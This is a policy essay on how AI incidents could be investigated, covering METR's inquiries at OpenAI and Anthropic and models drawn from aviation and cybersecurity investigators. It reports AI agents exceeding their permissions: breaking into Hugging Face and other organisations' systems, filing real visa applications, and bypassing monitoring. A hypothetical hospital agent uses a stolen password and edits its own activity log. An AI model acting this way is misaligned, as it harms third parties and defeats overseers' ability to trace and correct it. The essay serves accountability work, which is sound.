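Editorial independence was the weakest part of the investigation. The researchers chose their methods and drew their own conclusions, but OpenAI chose the period, agreed the questions and could remove almost any new fact. METR says in a footnote that the researchers also knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their main conclusions. The disclosure is unusually honest, but readers still can't tell which passages would otherwise have been tougher.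 The researchers did have good reason to protect future access, since a company that regretted inviting them could invite nobody next time.

The inquiry also relied on OpenAI's staff. The researchers spoke in some depth with nine employees and found them forthcoming. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may make employees more cautious with the next investigators.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

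On 9 September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The table compares the published terms with those at OpenAI.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days planned, six in the end | Eight weeks, which the two sides can agree to extend |
| Records | Almost entirely from one week | Include transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents |
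| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed | Employees may share confidential information |
| Amount of material | About 1,300 transcripts | Seven runs across the four incidents, plus the wider records |
| Redaction | Anything not already public | Not announced |

These terms are much better on time and access. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs, although the written agreement requires both sides to consent to an extension. The incidents are also far smaller. Each of the seven runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours and involved a single copy of Claude, so people can read much more of the evidence themselves. Anthropic has also published the full transcript of the incident that worries it most, so researchers who have no agreement with the company can check its interpretation.

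Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three incidents. In August, before the inquiry had properly begun, it was gathering records for METR when it found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The company also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had said that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September it thought that Claude had been too ready to dismiss evidence that they were real.

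METR doesn't seem to have published its findings yet. Its November report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models is separate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But that report suggests that investigators with good access may still not be fully free to publish what they find. METR said it had unprecedented access to Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

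## Investigating AI incidents at short notice

METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI gave it access. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, but a criminal investigation may never explain why a model misbehaved.

### Finding causes and assigning blame

Some investigations try to establish why something went wrong and how to prevent it from happening again, while others try to establish who broke a rule or owes compensation. Suppose an engineer switches off the software that monitors a company's AI agents, and that night the agents break into a customer's network. A prosecutor would want to know whether the engineer or a manager had been negligent. A safety investigator would want to know why one person could switch the software off, why no alarm sounded, and whether staff did this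 regularly. The engineer may be the only person who can answer that last question, but a competent lawyer would advise them not to, because the answer could be used against them.

Aviation learned early that people report more of their mistakes when they don't fear punishment. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration asked pilots to report their own mistakes, but many didn't trust an agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and now receives about 100,000 a year. In Denmark, a 2001 law made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. Controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, presumably keeping most such events to themselves, and filed 980 in the first year under the new system.

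AI companies have similar reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state then used the figure against it in court, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in October, so the company may have had little choice but to disclose it. Even so, other developers now have a reason to define "loss of control" as narrowly as they can.

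Outside investigators' reports can also be used to assign blame. On 9 September, two weeks after METR published its report on OpenAI, Senator Josh Hawley cited it in a letter calling the company's conduct "reckless", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. METR hadn't examined when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing.

Companies can still be held liable. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for the damage their products cause, as other manufacturers do, while METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about incidents (Krishnan (2026), *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Aviation has both liability and transparency because one body looks for causes while courts and regulators deal with fault. The protection for witnesses should cover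 honest accounts of mistakes, but not lying to investigators or destroying logs.

### METR's proposal of July 2026

METR published its proposal on 28 July, the day before its researchers entered OpenAI's offices. Under the proposal, AI companies would systematically record cases in which agents clearly violate the intentions of their developers or users. Independent researchers would lead, or at least thoroughly review, deeper investigations of the most serious cases. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

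Someone would have to define "most serious", and the amount of damage is a poor guide. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, but a model that looks for a live government system when a test breaks could cause much more damage elsewhere.

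Under METR's proposal, investigators would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it.

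The cause of an incident is much harder to establish than what happened. The blog post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a harmful action doesn't prove that a model knowingly acted against its developer, and that researchers who looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. METR therefore wants investigators to be able to run the models and recreate the incident themselves.

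Suppose an agent deletes a customer's backups. Investigators could put a copy of the agent in the same situation 200 times and find that it deletes the backups 60 times. They could then reword an ambiguous instruction and repeat the test. If the agent now deletes the backups only twice, the original wording probably caused most of the deletions. If it still deletes them 58 times, investigators should look at its training. METR suggests using AI tools to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests retraining the model without part of the data to see what changes, which could be very expensive for a large model.

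Investigators need the agent's original instructions and software tools as well as the model. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the setup used for ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide. If the rate fell that much in the example, the agent would delete the backups less than once in 200 attempts on average, and investigators could easily conclude that there was no problem.

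METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner by running a narrower inquiry. Its own inquiry at OpenAI was closer to the narrower kind.

### What a quick start requires

Most of the delay at the start of an investigation is avoidable, but only if governments, companies and investigators prepare before anything happens:

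- Companies need a legal duty to report, with a deadline in hours or days. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance research group, recommends extending this duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.
- Developers and deployers need to preserve logs, the exact version of the model and its setup. They should keep the logs where agents can't alter them. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as carefully as their most critical security systems. GovAI also wants records that reliably show which agent did what.
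- Investigators need to be on call. To have six people ready at all times, with each person on call one week in four, an organisation needs 24.
- Background checks, confidentiality terms and conflict-of-interest declarations need to be complete before the incident, because vetting alone can take about a month.
- Investigators need money for computing. METR's inquiry at OpenAI used about $300 worth of computing per transcript. At that rate, an incident with ten times as many transcripts would cost about $4 million.
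- Someone needs legal authority to enter the premises, copy records and question staff. Otherwise a company can delay an investigation simply by negotiating.

Of these, preserving evidence matters most, because a government can send more investigators later but can't recover a deleted log.

### A 30-day example

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule appointments. Its staff discover that the agent has used a pharmacist's password to log in to a drug supplier's ordering system, changed several orders, and edited its own activity record. The hospital's network keeps a separate log for 14 days. The developer has the agent's written reasoning and plans to replace the model on day 10. Forty other hospitals use the same agent.

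The table compares two versions of the next month. The delays in the right-hand column are similar to those at OpenAI, where METR reached an agreement eight days after the company's disclosure and received most of the transcripts after 25 days.

| Day | With preparation | Without preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hospital reports the incident, and an investigating body orders the hospital, developer and supplier to preserve their records | The hospital tells the developer, whose own staff begin to look into it |
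| 2 | Six investigators arrive and copy the logs and the model | The developer starts negotiating with an outside research group |
| 5 | The investigators warn the other 40 hospitals | The other hospitals still know nothing |
| 8 | The investigators start recreating the incident | The research group signs an agreement that covers only the developer |
| 10 | The developer replaces the model, but the investigators have a copy | The developer replaces the model and takes down the old setup |
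| 14 | The investigators compare the network log with the agent's edited record | The hospital's network deletes its log automatically |
| 25 | The investigators finish the main interviews | The research group receives most of the developer's records |
| 30 | The investigators publish the basic facts and keep looking for the cause | The research group can't tell what the agent removed from its record |

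Even the prepared team may not know the cause after 30 days. Its warning on day 5 probably helps patients more than the report does, because the same agent may be changing drug orders at other hospitals. The preparation also benefits the developer, because the log could show that the pharmacist had given the agent the password and told it to place orders, which would be evidence in the developer's favor.

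### How transport and cybersecurity investigators work

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, as well as serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It has about 400 staff and opens roughly 2,000 aviation cases a year, most of them involving small aircraft. For a major crash it sends a "go team" of specialists, sometimes a dozen or more, who take turns being on call around the clock and can leave within hours. The board can enter the site, inspect records and issue subpoenas.

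To draw on the knowledge of those involved, the NTSB can also make an airline, a manufacturer or a union a "party" to the investigation. The party supplies technical experts, who work under the board's direction. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers, and they don't write the board's conclusions. Under this system, engineers from OpenAI and Hugging Face would have worked on the same inquiry into the July break-in. Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own forensic analysis, and its engineers could have compared those records with OpenAI's.

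Parties to an investigation have an interest in its outcome, which may affect lawsuits worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A 2000 RAND study warned that this could compromise investigations of major crashes. An airline and a manufacturer can at least challenge each other's accounts. If an AI agent misbehaved entirely inside its developer's systems, the developer might be the only party, and the investigators would need enough expertise to challenge its account themselves.

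The board can discipline parties to an investigation. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information about its investigation into a door panel that had blown off a Boeing aircraft, because the company had discussed unpublished details with reporters. The same case shows why record-keeping matters. Investigators wanted the record of who had removed and refitted the panel at the factory, but nobody had written one, so even a subpoena could not have obtained it.

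US law bars the board's report and its finding of probable cause from lawsuits for damages, but lawyers can use its investigators' factual reports. This encourages cooperation without hiding the facts from victims. When the attorney general concludes that a crash may have been a deliberate crime, the FBI leads the investigation.

Cybersecurity had a much weaker imitation. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021, with up to 20 part-time members from government and industry. It had no subpoena power and no team ready to travel. Even so, it found in 2024 that Microsoft's "avoidable errors" had let hackers linked to China read American officials' email. The Trump administration ended the board in January 2025 (Mother Jones, *Rest assured*, 2026), while the board was examining Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks. The administration didn't need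 Congress to do this because an executive order had created the board.

Britain relies mostly on private firms to respond to cyberattacks. Its National Cyber Security Centre approves them at an enhanced level for attacks on nationally important networks and at a standard level for most other victims. A victim can therefore find a competent firm without judging its technical skills during a crisis. But the victim hires the firm, and the firm's main job is to stop the attack and restore the systems.

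The EU Cybersecurity Reserve, established by a 2025 law, is closer to a standing roster. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, contracts private firms in advance and sends them to help governments and other eligible bodies during large attacks. The reserve has €36 million for three years. Firms can use any unused prepaid hours to help prevent attacks.

| Organisation | Staff | First response | Report | Can it compel evidence? |
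|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | About 400 | Team leaves within hours | Preliminary findings in about 30 days, final report usually in one to two years | Yes |
| US Cyber Safety Review Board, until 2025 | Up to 20 part-time members | No emergency team | Five to eight months | No |
| British approved firms | Each firm's own staff | Often within hours for clients with a contract | Usually private, for the client | No |
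| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Contracted firms' staff | Answer to a request within 48 hours | Summary from the user within two months of the help ending | No |

A body that investigates AI incidents could copy both the reserve's contracts and the NTSB's legal powers. The contracts alone would provide skilled people quickly, but the company under investigation could still refuse them access.

### Who can investigate an AI incident now

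Several public bodies can demand information from AI companies, but none combines strong legal powers, technical expertise and a duty to publish the causes of an incident.

| Body | Powers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| California's emergency services office | Receives reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Narrow definition of an incident |
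| California's attorney general | Subpoenas, lawsuits and penalties | Has to prove that someone broke the law |
| New York | Will receive incident reports within 72 hours under a law due to take effect in January 2027 | No experience yet |
| EU AI Office | Receives reports of serious incidents; can demand documents, evaluate models and appoint independent experts | No outside investigation is compulsory |
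| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and UK AI Security Institute | Technical expertise and voluntary agreements with developers | Can't compel evidence |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Can compel documents, written answers and testimony | Investigates unfair or deceptive business practices |
| Committees of Congress | Can issue subpoenas and hold hearings | Few technical staff |

California officials said the July break-in didn't meet the threshold for compulsory reporting, according to GovAI. The state's law, SB 53, generally counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only if they show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice must make a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. But they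 don't have to routinely share the lessons with other developers, who may be about to make the same mistake.

In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a disclosure process, according to Hoefer. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. In The Indian Express, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called the lack of compulsory reporting "a big problem".

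Congress has had limited success in getting answers. According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled* (2026), House members asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August, and the company provided only some of them, a week late. Hawley's letter asked 16 questions, including why the company had continued the test. Hawley told Liu (2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*) that Altman then declined an invitation to testify at the September hearing. A subpoena would be harder to ignore, but senators would still need someone to tell them whether the answers made technical sense.

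The FTC went further in October, when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It also plans to subpoena third-party organisations. If these include evaluators, companies may become more reluctant to show evaluators anything embarrassing.

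#### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta's office calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

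The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The court could count many more than 80 violations, but if it counted each of 80 incidents as one, each defendant would owe only $200,000. A court order would matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size.

The lawsuit is a reasonable way to decide what OpenAI owes the public, but it is poorly suited to finding out how to prevent another break-in. It could reveal a lot, because the state can question OpenAI's staff under oath and demand documents METR never saw. But both sides will select the evidence that helps their case, much of it may stay confidential, and a settlement could end the case before anyone establishes the cause. A trial could also be years away, and by then OpenAI will have replaced the models several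 times.

### A board, a roster or a unit in an existing agency

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal investigative agency modelled on the NTSB. They argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine the July break-in, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. The agency they propose could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it could open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger and would have to limit it to the incident involved. It would also take priority over other agencies, so that a company wouldn't face several investigations of the same facts.

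Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The board could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings and recommendations, but it wouldn't regulate anyone, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The bill would also set up a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. The board would investigate major cybersecurity incidents, so it could examine AI agents that broke into a hospital's network, but probably not a chatbot that gave the hospital's patients dangerous advice.

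The president would appoint the board's five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. This could cause long delays. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and also has five seats, had only one member for about a year and a half, starting in 2020. A law creating an AI board should therefore let career staff start an investigation without waiting for a vote.

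A standing roster of private investigators would be much quicker to set up. A public body could vet a few specialist groups now, sign contracts with them and pay them to keep people available. It would also choose which group to send, so a company couldn't pick its own investigator. But the same few groups do most of the evaluations, so they would often have to investigate companies they work with. METR, for example, would have to explain why the free computing it gets from AI companies didn't affect its independence. A roster also has no legal powers of its own, and groups busy with audits may have no one to send when an incident happens.

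An existing agency could lend a new unit its lawyers, offices and, in some cases, legal powers. The choice of agency would largely determine what the unit could do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most relevant expertise but can't compel evidence. The FTC can, but engineers might be reluctant to talk to a unit inside an agency that brings cases against companies like theirs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has experience with emergencies, but the Trump administration has cut a third of its workforce. A unit in the Department of War would be investigating the department's own suppliers, such as OpenAI, which has a military contract worth up to $200 million.

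The best arrangement would probably be a small permanent board with subpoena powers and a roster of specialists it could call on, which would require a law. Until Congress passes one, a civilian agency could set up the roster and write its terms into agreements with the companies, including a promise by the companies to preserve evidence and admit whichever group the agency sends. The White House accord contains no such promise, but its six signatories could add one without legislation.

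### Whether there would be enough work

Some serious AI incidents already happen every month, so a permanent staff of investigators may not be wasteful. The totals are hard to compare because companies define incidents differently. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models bypassed monitoring or safeguards, mostly in internal tests and without known harm.

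Most of these cases need only a brief look. If there were 20,000 a year and each took ten minutes, two people could screen them all. If five of those cases led to full inquiries, each taking six people 16 weeks, the inquiries would need another 12 people. The total of 14 is well below the 24 needed to keep six investigators on call. A fully permanent staff would therefore have spare time to check whether companies had made the repairs they promised and to run drills to test whether companies could produce their logs within a day.

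But 24 investigators would be about as many as METR's entire technical staff. Their salaries would total about $9.5 million a year at the middle of METR's pay range. Hiring them all at once would also leave the evaluation groups badly short of staff. Eight permanent investigators and 16 people on the roster could cover the same shifts, but those on the roster would spend more than a third of their time on investigations, and their employers would need to plan audits around that.

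The variety of incidents is a stronger objection. Someone who can trace how an agent stole a password may know nothing about how a chatbot affects a suicidal teenager. The NTSB faces a similar problem with aircraft, ships and pipelines. It has specialists for each, who share lawyers, laboratories and methods. AI investigators could also share much of their work, such as preserving logs, interviewing staff and recreating what a model did. But the teenager's case would require a psychologist, access to medical records and the family's consent, which a team set up to investigate break-ins would not have ready. A new board could begin with incidents involving agents, since the first investigators already have some experience with them, and recruit other specialists before widening its range of cases.
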